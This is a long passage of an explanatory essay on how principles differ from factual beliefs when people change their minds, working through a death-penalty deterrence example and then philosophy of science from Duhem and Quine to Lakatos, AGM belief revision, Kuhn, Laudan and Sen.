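# Principles and factual beliefs: what changes when people change their minds

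## What is the difference between a principle and a factual belief?

A principle is a standard that a person uses to judge acts, policies or evidence, such as "prevent avoidable deaths" or "follow the evidence". A factual belief is a belief about how the world is, which evidence can support or undermine. A person's stance, or position on a particular question such as a policy, usually rests on both. So when someone moves to the opposite stance (a reversal), the change may have started with either one. People who reverse themselves often say that they changed their minds about the facts and kept the same principles. Philosophers have worked on the distinction between principles and factual beliefs for centuries, and social scientists have more recently studied how well it describes real people.

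Suppose a woman supports the death penalty only because she thinks it deters murder. She then becomes convinced that it doesn't, and now opposes it. Her principle is roughly that the state should execute a murderer if doing so saves innocent lives that a milder punishment would not, and otherwise should not kill. Her factual belief was that executions save such lives by deterring murder. She changed her position because she rejected that belief, while her principle stayed the same.

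The "otherwise" matters because if her principle were only "use whatever saves lives", the news about deterrence would remove her reason for supporting executions without giving her a reason to oppose them. To oppose them, she must already have objected to killing but thought the lives saved outweighed that objection.

A man who thinks murderers deserve to die can accept the same evidence about deterrence and still support the death penalty, because his support doesn't depend on how executions affect other people. But it does depend on his belief that courts convict the right people, so a run of exonerations might change his mind.

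| | Principle | Belief about deterrence | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, before | Execute only if it saves lives that a milder penalty would not | Executions deter murder | Supports |
| Woman, after | The same | Executions do not deter murder | Opposes |
| Man, before | Murderers deserve death | Either | Supports |
| Man, after | The same | Executions do not deter murder | Supports |

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" only if a person would keep it under every conceivable revision of factual assumptions. Her principle may not be basic in this sense, but she only has to keep it under this one revision.

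Many real supporters resemble the man. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Cerda, 2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 3,554 US adults, in which 66% supported the death penalty, 68% called it morally justified for crimes like murder, and 59% said it does not deter serious crime. (Polls differ on the level of support. Gallup's *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reported 49% in November.) According to the breakdown in Pew Research Center's *Supporters of the death penalty think it is morally justified* (2026), 50% of supporters think the penalty deters, against 17% of opponents. So about half of supporters don't say they hold the belief that the woman's support depended on, and the other half may hold it without basing their support on it. *Americans: "Eye for an Eye" Top Reason for Death Penalty* (Swift) reports that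 when Gallup asked supporters in 2014 to give their reasons in their own words, 35% said "an eye for an eye" and 14% said "they deserve it". Only 7% gave the reason that Swift labels deterrence, and even that seems to mean stopping an offender from killing again rather than scaring off others.

Whether the woman's new belief is correct is a separate question. A National Research Council committee reviewed more than three decades of research in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012). It concluded that the studies were uninformative about whether capital punishment lowers homicide rates, raises them or has no effect, and that they therefore favored neither side. Oliphant (2022), in *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates*, compared Illinois, New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania with synthetic controls, which are weighted blends of other states used to estimate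 what would have happened without a moratorium. Homicides fell in all four states, but not by a statistically significant amount. This gives the woman's belief some support, though failing to detect a deterrent effect doesn't show that there is none.

With evidence like this, it helps to speak of credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The woman's credence that executions deter crime may just fall until they no longer seem worth it to her, even if she is never certain either way. Decision theory offers a way to calculate that point.

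### Why the same evidence moves her and not him

David Hume gave the classic explanation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morals begin with statements using "is" and "is not", then switch to "ought" and "ought not" without explaining the step. Since an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", it needs a reason of its own. "Executions do not deter murder" is an "is" statement, so it implies nothing about what a state ought to do without a further premise. Combined with the woman's premise, it leads to opposition to the death penalty, but it is irrelevant given the man's premise.

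Hume thought reason could influence conduct in only two ways. People can use it to discover that a proper object of their passions exists, or to discover causes and effects, and so the means to what they want. The woman's discovery is about causes and effects. Hume also considered such mistakes innocent. Someone who misjudges how to reach a fruit, or expects it to be delicious and finds it disagreeable, is "more to be lamented than blamed", and nobody treats the error as a character flaw. That may be partly why people like to describe their own reversals as factual. The woman's pride would presumably suffer more if she had held a bad principle than it does from having been wrong about deterrence.

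Some philosophers don't accept that there is a gap between "is" and "ought". Naturalists, as the American philosopher Charles Stevenson describes them in *Facts and Values* (1963), identify an ethical judgment with some kind of scientific statement. One such view is that "good" means what most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences. On a view like that, a statement about what ought to be is a complicated statement about what is. The example of the woman and the man doesn't depend on rejecting naturalism, because the two would still rely on different premises, and homicide statistics would still be relevant to hers and not to his.

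The later idea of direction of fit draws a similar line between states of mind. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, trace it to Elizabeth Anscombe's anecdote about a man who shops with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record because they should change when they don't match the world, while desires are like the list because people try to change the world to match them. The woman's belief in deterrence is like the record. Her wish that fewer people die by murder is like the list, and news of more murders gives her no reason to drop it.

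The philosopher Michael Smith tried to turn this metaphor into a claim about how the two states behave. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when things appear otherwise to its holder, whereas a desire that it be so tends to last and to lead its holder to bring it about. Sobel and Copp think this fails. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing the road is dry. The appearance would change the driver's mind only if the driver took it to be accurate. But taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, so the account would explain belief in terms of belief. They also argue that some desires don't last. A fair-weather football fan wants the 49ers to win, but stops wanting it once they start to lose.

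As these examples show, a factual belief can be as hard to give up as any principle, and a desire can disappear at the first bad result. How firmly a person holds something therefore does not show which of the two it is. Sobel and Copp do accept that beliefs and desires are subject to different norms. That is enough to tell them apart in the woman's case, because good evidence against deterrence is a reason for her to stop believing in it but not to stop caring about victims.

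Stevenson applied the distinction to arguments between people. Two people disagree in belief when one believes something the other denies, so their beliefs cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when one favors something the other does not, so their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. He adds that neither is content to leave the other's view unchallenged. Most ethical arguments contain both kinds of disagreement. In his main example, a union and a company disagree in attitude about a pay rise, and may also hold different beliefs about the cost of living or the company's earnings. The disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will dismiss this as true but irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the pay rise.

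Before her reversal, the woman's quarrel with an opponent who shared her principle was a disagreement in attitude that rested on a disagreement in belief. If they had settled the question of deterrence, both disagreements would have ended. After her reversal, she and the man may agree about every study anyone has run and still be on opposite sides, and another study will not resolve their dispute. Stevenson insisted that such a dispute could outlast complete agreement on the facts, but he declined to say how likely that was in practice.

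His word "attitude" covers every way of being for or against a thing, so it can hide the difference between the woman's stance on executions, which reversed, and her concern for innocent life, which did not change. "Attitudes are often functions of beliefs," he wrote, and her stance on executions is an attitude that depends on her beliefs.

An outsider has trouble seeing any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* recounts his example of a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. The expert may think the opening is strong, or may be being kind. An observer would see the same moves if the expert's desire to win came and went while beliefs about the opening stayed fixed, or if those beliefs changed while the desire to win stayed fixed. Stevenson also treated a person's moral uncertainty as a kind of disagreement with oneself, an idea that extends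 easily to the woman's disagreement with her earlier self. She and her critics need to know whether she and her earlier self differ in more than their beliefs.

### Three things people call principles

The claim "My principles have not changed" is hard to assess because people use the word "principles" for different things. Often they mean moral or practical values, like the woman's rule about when the state may kill. Sometimes they mean rules for handling evidence, such as "do not treat a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none". Sometimes they mean a deeply held theoretical assumption. For example, an economist might call it a principle that people respond to incentives, and conclude that potential murderers weigh the risk of execution.

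That last claim is a factual belief because it describes how people behave and could be false. The National Research Council committee found that much of the research had simply assumed that potential murderers respond to the objective risk of execution. The committee doubted that potential murderers could even estimate this risk, given that states had executed only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976. Findings can depend heavily on such assumptions. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty: Partial Identification Analysis Using Repeated Cross Sections*, some assumptions imply that adopting a death penalty statute raises homicide, and others imply that it deters homicide. Two people with the same values and data could therefore still disagree because of an assumption that each of them calls a principle.

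Rules for evidence are harder to classify. Whether a rule tends to lead to true beliefs is partly a factual question, but the rule itself is a standard for what to believe, and a person can keep it while most of her beliefs change.

The difference affects what the woman is entitled to say. If she came to doubt deterrence because she stopped believing that people respond to incentives, the change might feel like a conversion and might well unsettle her views on fines and taxes too, but her values would be the same. Suppose instead that she used to rely on statistical studies and now relies on the impressions of police officers she knows. Her belief about deterrence could reverse without any new study or change in the world. She could then truthfully say that she had kept her values, but not that she had kept her principles, because she changed her standard for evidence.

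### New information and a changed world

In the original case, the woman learned something about a world that had not changed. If her new belief is right, executions were not deterring anyone while she supported them, and she had been mistaken all along. People can also reverse their position because the world changes.

Her principle requires a comparison between execution and milder punishments. According to the National Research Council committee, the relevant question about deterrence is also comparative, namely what execution adds to the effect of other available penalties, such as life without parole. Suppose her state used to release murderers after fifteen years, and the threat of execution prevented killings that the threat of fifteen years in prison would not have. The legislature then introduces life without parole, which deters murder as well as execution does. Execution no longer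 saves any additional lives, so she must now oppose it on the same principle, even though she was not mistaken before.

Both women could say "the facts have changed", but they now hold different beliefs about the past. The woman who learned of her mistake now rejects the claim that executions were saving lives twenty years ago, so she has to conclude that by her own standard the state should not have carried them out. The woman whose state changed its sentencing law still accepts that claim, so she can defend both her old stance and her new one. Neither has changed her principle, as a third woman would if she decided that the state must never kill, however many lives it would save.

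It is unclear whether anyone, including the woman herself, should believe her when she says that only the facts changed. She might have come to find executions repugnant first, perhaps because her friends did, and only then have begun to find the case against deterrence convincing. She would still vote the same way and offer the same explanation. Fritz's *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* distinguishes a genuine change of mind from hypocrisy, but outward behavior alone cannot separate the two. A sincere priest and one who has lost his faith but carries on out of complacency may behave identically, differing only in their beliefs and motives. The woman might also be sincere but mistaken about her own mind. If the National Research Council's committee was right that the research it reviewed points neither way, that research alone could not have justified her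 new certainty, so something else may have influenced her.

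## How does philosophy of science separate what is held fixed from what is revised?

Suppose an economist calls it a principle that people respond to incentives, then reads a careful study in which researchers found no sign that executions deter murder. The economist could decide that incentives matter less than economists usually suppose, or could keep the principle and decide that potential murderers don't know how likely execution is, or that the homicide figures are unreliable. The study alone doesn't settle which conclusion is right. Scientists face the same choice whenever a prediction fails, and philosophers of science have used the history of such failures to work out what scientists hold on to and why.

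### A failed prediction refutes a bundle of assumptions

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, gave the general argument in 1906. As Duhem explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, nobody in physics can derive a prediction from a single hypothesis. The physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and whatever else affects the result. Let H be the hypothesis under test, A all the other assumptions taken together, and O the predicted observation. Then the reasoning is:

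1. If H and A are both true, O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore H and A are not both true.

This leaves open whether H is false, or A, or both. A may stand for dozens of assumptions, any of which could be false.

In one of Duhem's examples, F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a ray of polarized light is parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45° should produce alternating dark and light bands. He found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's assumption by dropping Wiener's and measuring brightness by potential energy instead.

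Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and check each wheel, but a doctor can't dissect the patient and has to infer the cause from symptoms that affect the whole body.

Duhem didn't think the choice of what to revise was arbitrary. Physicists also rely on what he called good sense, meaning reasons that guide a choice without logically compelling it. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light by adding one correction after another. He gave up the theory after Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the opposite of what it implied. Biot could have kept the theory by changing his assumptions about how the particles behave in water, but Duhem thought this would have shown a lack of good sense. He admitted that good sense is vague and that opposing camps both claim to have it. He also thought vanity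 distorts it by making physicists too lenient toward their own systems and too harsh toward other people's.

### Quine's web of belief

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to everything people believe. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he pictured a person's beliefs as a single fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with those beliefs, the person has to change something but has many options. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none there, would normally drop that belief. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out, the person could instead change a belief about what brick looks like or which street this is, or even attribute the experience to hallucination.

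Quine concluded that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere, and that "no statement is immune to revision", not even the laws of logic. Some people had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, on which either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine saw no difference in principle between that proposal and the replacement of Newton's physics with Einstein's.

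Quine accepted that some beliefs are far more stable than others. He called the stable ones central and the others close to the edge, meaning that people are relatively likely, in practice, to revise a statement near the edge when an experience surprises them. People prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible and to keep them simple, so they give up the belief that there are houses on Elm Street long before they give up arithmetic. Centrality is therefore a matter of degree, and it describes people's habits of revision.

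Quine's examples range from geography to physics and logic, and all of them, even those at the center of the web, are about how things are. The economist's belief about incentives may well be one of the central ones. If so, to call it a principle is to say how reluctant the economist is to give it up.

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, thought that many writers had inferred far too much from Quine. His *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) mainly objects that they confused what is possible with what is reasonable. People may be psychologically able to keep any belief whatever happens, but that doesn't mean they would be justified in keeping it. Even if deductive logic alone doesn't pick out one response to a failed prediction, logic together with the ordinary rules of scientific reasoning may do so.

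The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on underdetermination replies on Quine's behalf that the rules of scientific reasoning are themselves part of the web, so people could revise them too, and each revised web is likely to look rational by its own rules. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the rules as beyond question, but it gives the economist no reason to revise any particular rule today. An economist who protected the principle about incentives by declaring every police record a forgery would be unreasonable by any standard economists now use. Opinion among philosophers of science seems to follow this split. According to Severo (2012), they widely accept the modest claim that hypotheses are tested in groups, but still dispute the stronger claim that evidence fails to determine theory.

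### Lakatos, and two planets that strayed

Imre Lakatos separated fixed claims from revisable ones more sharply than Quine did. He thought that scientists work in research programmes, each of which is a series of theories sharing a "hard core" of central claims. Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, scientists change the belt and keep the core.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two reasons why experiments rarely threaten the core: scientists in the programme decline to blame it for failed predictions, and it usually predicts nothing by itself. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation imply nothing about what we will see in the night sky until an astronomer adds the positions, masses and velocities of particular bodies. A programme also includes hints about how to repair the belt. For example,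 if a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian astronomer should look for another body whose gravity is pulling on it.

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path they had calculated from Newton's laws and the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and dropped the assumption. Each independently calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of the place Le Verrier had given him.

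Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun shifts a little with each circuit. After allowing for the pull of the other planets, astronomers still could not explain about 43 seconds of arc of this shift per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier tried the remedy that had worked before and proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades and never confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, which replaced the Newtonian hard core, accounts for the missing shift without an extra planet.

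| | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core | Newton's laws | Newton's laws |
| Change to the protective belt | An eighth planet | A planet inside Mercury's orbit |
| Result of the search | Neptune, found in 1846 | Nothing |
| What scientists finally gave up | The assumption of seven planets | Newton's theory of gravity |

The astronomers who looked for Vulcan reasoned exactly as those who found Neptune had. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on underdetermination therefore casts doubt on how much Duhem's good sense helps, since good sense would have led astronomers to make the same choice both times.

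Lakatos proposed judging a programme by its results over time. A programme is progressive if its new theories predict facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. *Lakatos, Imre (1922–1974)* contrasts the Neptune hypothesis with Philip Gosse's explanation of fossils. Gosse believed that God created the world in 4004 BC, and he proposed that God had created the fossils along with everything else. This removed the conflict but gave nobody anything new to look for, whereas astronomers could use the Neptune hypothesis to decide where to point a telescope. The Vulcan hypothesis falls between the two, because it made a definite new prediction that failed.

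By this standard, and under Lakatos's first definition of a novel fact, Einstein's success with Mercury should have counted for rather little, because astronomers had known about the shift for more than half a century. Lakatos preferred Einstein's prediction that two stars would appear a different distance apart when the Sun is near them in the sky, which astronomers can check during an eclipse. Nobody had thought of measuring this before.

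The standard also doesn't set a date by which a scientist should stop defending a core, and a degenerating programme can recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported that people were scoring far higher on IQ tests than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain that difference, and the environmental programme moved ahead.

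Lakatos explains how a scientist can reasonably keep some claims fixed while changing others to fit the evidence. But Newton's laws describe how bodies move, and strictly speaking they turned out to be wrong. An astronomer who held them fixed in 1846 was keeping a factual belief, like the economist's belief about incentives.

### Friedman's relativized a priori

Lakatos's core is fixed because scientists decide to protect it. The American philosopher Michael Friedman argued in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001) that some parts of a theory are special because nobody could state or test the rest without them.

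The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that Euclidean geometry and the basic principles of Newton's physics are a priori, meaning that their justification does not come from experience. He thought people must presuppose them to know anything about physical objects. Einstein's theory of relativity, in which space is not Euclidean, seemed to refute him. In 1920 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach replied that Kant had combined two ideas about a priori principles, that they are true for all time and that they are constitutive, meaning that they help define the objects a science studies. Reichenbach thought relativity had refuted only the first idea, so a later theory could have constitutive principles of its own.

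Rudolf Carnap made a similar distinction for languages. Once scientists have adopted a linguistic framework, with its logic and its rules for using terms, they can answer questions inside it by looking at the evidence. Adopting the framework is a practical choice about which language is convenient. Quine replied in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that scientists choose ordinary hypotheses on practical grounds too, so the two kinds of choice differ only in degree.

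Friedman thought Quine had missed an asymmetry between the parts of a theory that are tested and the parts that the tests presuppose. He illustrated it with Newton's law of gravitation, which concerns how masses accelerate toward one another. To make the law precise, a physicist needs the calculus, which defines acceleration at an instant, and the laws of motion, which pick out suitable frames of reference for measuring it. Without these, astronomers would have nothing definite to test against the planets' motions. In Einstein's theory, the corresponding presuppositions are the geometry of curved spaces and the equivalence principle, which is roughly that gravity and acceleration have the same effects over small regions. Astronomers test the equations relating curvature to matter.

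Friedman separated Newton's laws of motion from the law of gravitation, whereas Lakatos put both in the hard core. For Friedman, the law of gravitation is an empirical claim, however firmly astronomers held it, and the laws of motion are among its presuppositions. He called such presuppositions a "relativized" a priori because they are fixed only relative to a particular theory.

Duhem had already discussed how physicists come to abandon such principles. According to the law of inertia, a body free from outside influence moves in a straight line at constant speed. If an observation contradicts this when physicists measure motion relative to the Earth, they can measure it relative to the Sun instead, and then relative to the distant stars. Poincaré concluded that no experiment could ever refute such a principle. Duhem agreed that nobody could refute it in isolation, but thought that physicists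 might one day abandon it along with the whole system built on it. His precedent was the principle that light travels in straight lines. For thousands of years people were so sure of it that carpenters and surveyors used it to check whether a line was straight, but physicists gave it up because they grew tired of explaining away diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles.

Friedman's line between constitutive principles and empirical claims is harder to draw than his examples suggest. The equivalence principle rests on the finding that all bodies fall at the same rate, which physicists had tested long before Einstein. Friedman accepted this and held that Einstein had turned an empirical finding into a presupposition. If he is right, a claim can gain or lose the role of constitutive principle.

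If a framework determines what counts as a possible answer, how could anyone have good reasons to change frameworks? Friedman argued that decades of philosophical debate about geometry and mechanics before 1915, by Hermann von Helmholtz, Ernst Mach, Poincaré and others, made Einstein's theory an intelligible option for people trained in the old framework. The new theory also keeps Newton's as an approximation for weak gravity and low speeds. This makes the change look less like a conversion, although the presuppositions remain open to revision.

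### The logic of giving things up

Logicians have a precise version of the choice that Duhem described. The standard one is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out, a person's beliefs form a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything it logically implies. The theory has two main operations:

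- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes the sentence p, along with enough other sentences that the remainder no longer implies p. It adds nothing.
- Revision, written K \* p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

A person can revise their beliefs K by p in two steps, first contracting K by the negation of p (¬p) and then adding p. This is written K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where "+" means adding a sentence together with everything that now follows. The theory treats each belief as simply held or not held. The corresponding rule for degrees of belief is conditionalization, which sets the new credence in H after learning E equal to the old credence in H given E.

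There is usually more than one way to contract a set of beliefs, and Gärdenfors proposed choosing among them with a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment. Entrenchment is how reluctant a person is to give up a belief when something must be given up to restore consistency. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can consistently keep p and drop q. It follows that "p and q" is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of its two parts. Only logical truths have the highest rank.

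The case of Uranus needs just three sentences. An astronomer in 1840 believes all of them, ranked here from least to most entrenched:

| | Sentence | After Uranus strays |
|---|---|---|
| S | There are only seven planets | Given up |
| N | Newton's laws hold | Kept |
| C | If S and N are true, Uranus follows the calculated path | Kept |

The three beliefs together imply X, that Uranus follows the calculated path. The astronomer then observes that it does not, and so has to contract by X. Dropping any one of the three would be enough to stop them from implying X. Under Gärdenfors's rule, a belief q survives contraction by X only if "X or q" is more entrenched than X.

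Suppose the astronomer believed X only because of the other three, so that X is no more entrenched than S, the weakest of them. N implies "X or N", so "X or N" is at least as entrenched as N and therefore ranks above X. N is therefore kept, and so is C by the same argument, but S is not. N and C together imply "if S, then X", so that conditional also ranks above X. But X is logically equivalent to "X or S" combined with "if S, then X", and a combination is only as entrenched as its weaker part. The weaker part must be "X or S", which therefore ranks no higher than X, so S is given up.

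Once the astronomer adds the observation that X is false, N and C imply that S is also false, so the revised belief set includes the claim that there are planets beyond the seven known ones. In Mercury's case, an astronomer with the same ordering would again conclude that there is another planet. To reach Einstein's result, the astronomer would have to rank Newton's laws below the assumption about the planets. AGM describes what follows from an ordering but offers no way to tell which ordering is right.

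None of the three sentences expresses a value, and the most entrenched, C, is mathematical. Gärdenfors suggested that people should rank beliefs by their explanatory power and general usefulness in inquiry, which is why laws of nature usually outrank single facts. A belief can rank high on both without being a standard for judging anything. Makinson later described a variant in which a person never gives up a core set of beliefs and rejects any new information that contradicts it. The core could consist of moral standards or of factual claims, such as claims about the shape of the Earth.

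The same formal tools apply to norms. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes to legal codes, where a judge or legislature may have to decide which of two conflicting rules to give up. Logicians who apply AGM to norms have had to modify it extensively, but the ordering still shows only which rule to give up first. A person might hold a moral standard so loosely that she would give it up before most of her beliefs about her own street.

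People who react differently to the same news don't necessarily have different values either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, but Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy only because he thinks she will vote with her party. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. Abe and Bob need not differ in any principle, unlike the woman and the man in the death penalty example.

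### Kuhn's five criteria

Values do enter science when someone has to decide which theory is worth keeping. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher best known for his account of scientific revolutions, listed five criteria in "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977):

- Accuracy: the theory's consequences agree with the results of observation and experiment.
- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
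- Scope: its consequences extend well beyond the facts that it was first meant to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena or new relationships.

Accuracy and simplicity are standards for judging theories, unlike Newton's laws, which are part of a theory. Kuhn thought that scientists on both sides of a revolution share these standards, so an astronomer can give up an Earth-centered universe for a Sun-centered one and still value accuracy and simplicity.

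Scientists who share the criteria can still disagree, because each criterion is imprecise and the criteria can conflict. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler changed it decades later. It was also inconsistent with the physics of the time, which explained why stones fall by placing the Earth at the center of the universe. Its advantage was simplicity, but only in one sense. It explained the main irregularities in the planets' motions with fewer circles, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work as in Ptolemy's system. An astronomer who cared most about consistency therefore had good reason to stay with Ptolemy, while one who cared most about this kind of simplicity had good reason to switch. Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values that influence a choice rather than rules that dictate it.

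Such disagreements make the values easier to see. Carrier argues in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* that when scientists prefer one of several theories that fit the observations equally well, their choice reveals commitments that the evidence can't account for. Laudan's *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social* lists familiar examples, such as the rules that a theory should explain different kinds of facts and explain why its rivals succeeded. Wanting truth alone doesn't obviously justify these rules. A theory about planets and comets can't be more probable than the part about planets alone, since the whole can be true only if that part is. Scientists who prefer the theory with wider scope therefore want something besides the best chance of being right.

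Kuhn thought that accuracy, scope and fruitfulness are lasting criteria for judging theories, provided that the list stays short and the descriptions stay vague. But how scientists apply these criteria, and how much weight they give each one, has changed a great deal. For a long time astronomers were almost alone in expecting accuracy to mean numerical agreement, and chemists came to expect it only around the end of the eighteenth century. Two chemists a century apart could therefore both sincerely value accuracy and still demand quite different things of a theory. Kuhn added that changes in how the criteria were applied or weighted often accompanied changes in theory.

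### Laudan's objection: aims change too

Laudan thought that even Kuhn separated values too sharply from facts. In *Science and Values* (1984), he criticized a hierarchical model that he found in much of the earlier philosophy of science. On this model, scientists settle disputes about facts by appealing to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to shared aims. If they disagree about aims, they have nothing further to appeal to.

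Laudan also objected to the idea that theories, methods and aims all change together in a revolution. Suppose scientists move at once from theory T, method M and aim A to T\*, M\* and A\*. The old side will judge the change by M and A, and the new side by M\* and A\*, so neither can give the other a reason it would accept. Laudan thought that in practice the changes come one at a time. Scientists might first accept T\* because it does better by the old method and aim. What they learn from T\* might then lead them to a better method, and later to a different aim. At each step they hold some things fixed and use them to judge the rest.

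In Laudan's reticulated model of science, theories, methods and aims each constrain the other two, and none is the foundation. Moral philosophers have a related idea, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and particular judgments to fit each other.

Drug trials show how learning a fact can change a method while its aim, finding out whether a drug works, stays the same. Doctors once compared patients who took a drug with patients who took nothing. Then they learned that people may report feeling better simply because they expect to, so they began giving the comparison group a dummy pill. When they learned that researchers' expectations could also affect the results, they stopped telling the researchers who had received which pill.

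According to Laudan, facts can undermine an aim in two ways. The first is by showing that nobody can achieve it. From Aristotle's time well into the seventeenth century, many natural philosophers wanted knowledge of nature that was certain and beyond correction. But their methods could not provide it. A generalization from observed cases may fail in the next case, and a false hypothesis can have true consequences, so even a long run of successful predictions does not prove a hypothesis true. By the nineteenth century most scientists had stopped asking for infallible knowledge and accepted theories that were probable or open to correction. They had changed a standard for what counts as scientific knowledge partly because of what they had learned about inquiry.

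The second way is to expose a conflict between the aims scientists profess and the theories they accept. Many eighteenth-century followers of Newton said that science should avoid hypotheses about things nobody can observe, but some of the most successful theories of electricity and heat relied on invisible fluids. Defenders of such theories, including David Hartley and Georges-Louis Le Sage, argued for a method that allowed these hypotheses if their consequences fit the facts. Scientists eventually gave up the prohibition and kept this kind of theory.

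Critics have attacked the first argument more than the second. One objection is that people sensibly pursue ideals they can't fully reach. An engineer can aim to remove all measurement error, knowing some will remain, because trying reduces it. Laudan's rule seems to forbid this, and it is unclear how to tell an impossible goal from a very difficult one. Laudan even counted truth among the unreachable aims, because he thought scientists could not recognize a true theory if they had one. His critics replied that fallible signs of truth are enough to make it worth pursuing. *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* also criticizes Laudan for never saying systematically what cognitive values are, and for giving only brief examples such as truth, coherence, simplicity and predictive fertility.

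A deeper difficulty is that the belief that nobody can have infallible knowledge does not by itself imply that people should stop seeking it. The natural philosophers also needed a standard, such as "do not spend effort on aims that cannot be achieved". If they held that standard all along, one of their principles stayed the same while a new factual belief led them to drop another. Perhaps they had wanted the most reliable knowledge available, and had asked for certainty only because they thought they could get it. Laudan could answer that, on his model, the standard about achievable aims is also open to criticism. But he would need a case other than the history of infallible knowledge, in which a discovery led scientists to reject that standard.

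The history of science, then, supports the view that standards are more stable than theories. The standard that theories should agree with observation has outlasted Ptolemy's astronomy and Newton's theory of gravity, and scientists had to keep some standard fixed to judge the replacements. But the demand for certainty had also lasted about two thousand years before it was given up, and Newton's laws had survived the anomalies in Uranus's orbit before they failed to explain Mercury's. A scientist can therefore truthfully say, "I kept this standard when I changed my mind about that theory," but the record gives much less support to the claim that no discovery could ever change the standard.

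## Can a principle be independent of every fact?

Natural philosophers gave up the demand for certainty partly because of what they had learned about inquiry. Many people would expect moral principles to be less vulnerable to new evidence. They might say that evidence could show that a policy fails, but not that cruelty is acceptable. Amartya Sen thought that people could never prove that a principle they hold is immune to evidence in this way. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that principles that depend on facts must ultimately rest on principles that don't.

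### "Would you still say so if...?"

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, Sen (1967) called a value judgement basic to a person if no change in her factual beliefs would make her revise it, and non-basic otherwise. His test is to describe different circumstances and ask whether she would still make the same judgement.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam quotes several of Sen's examples in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004). In one, someone judges that a country's economic situation is better whenever its national income rises, after adjusting for inflation. If she would not say the same when the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer, her judgement is non-basic. But if a person would not think it justifiable to kill a human being in any situation, "do not kill" is basic for that person.

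The woman in the death penalty example stopped supporting executions when she changed her mind about deterrence, so her support was a non-basic judgement. Her underlying principle is non-basic too if she would not want the state to execute a murderer, even to save innocent lives, once surgeons had removed a brain tumor that had caused the murderer's violence.

Sen's main example starts with the judgement that a government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output. People who hold this view usually rely on a theory about inflation. The simplest version is MV = PY, where M is the amount of money, V is how many times a year people spend each dollar on average, P is the price level and Y is output. For small changes, inflation is roughly the growth rate of M plus that of V, minus that of Y. When the money supply grows by 5% and output grows by 2%, prices rise by about 3%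 if V is constant. But if V falls by 3% because people are holding on to their money, prices stay roughly level.

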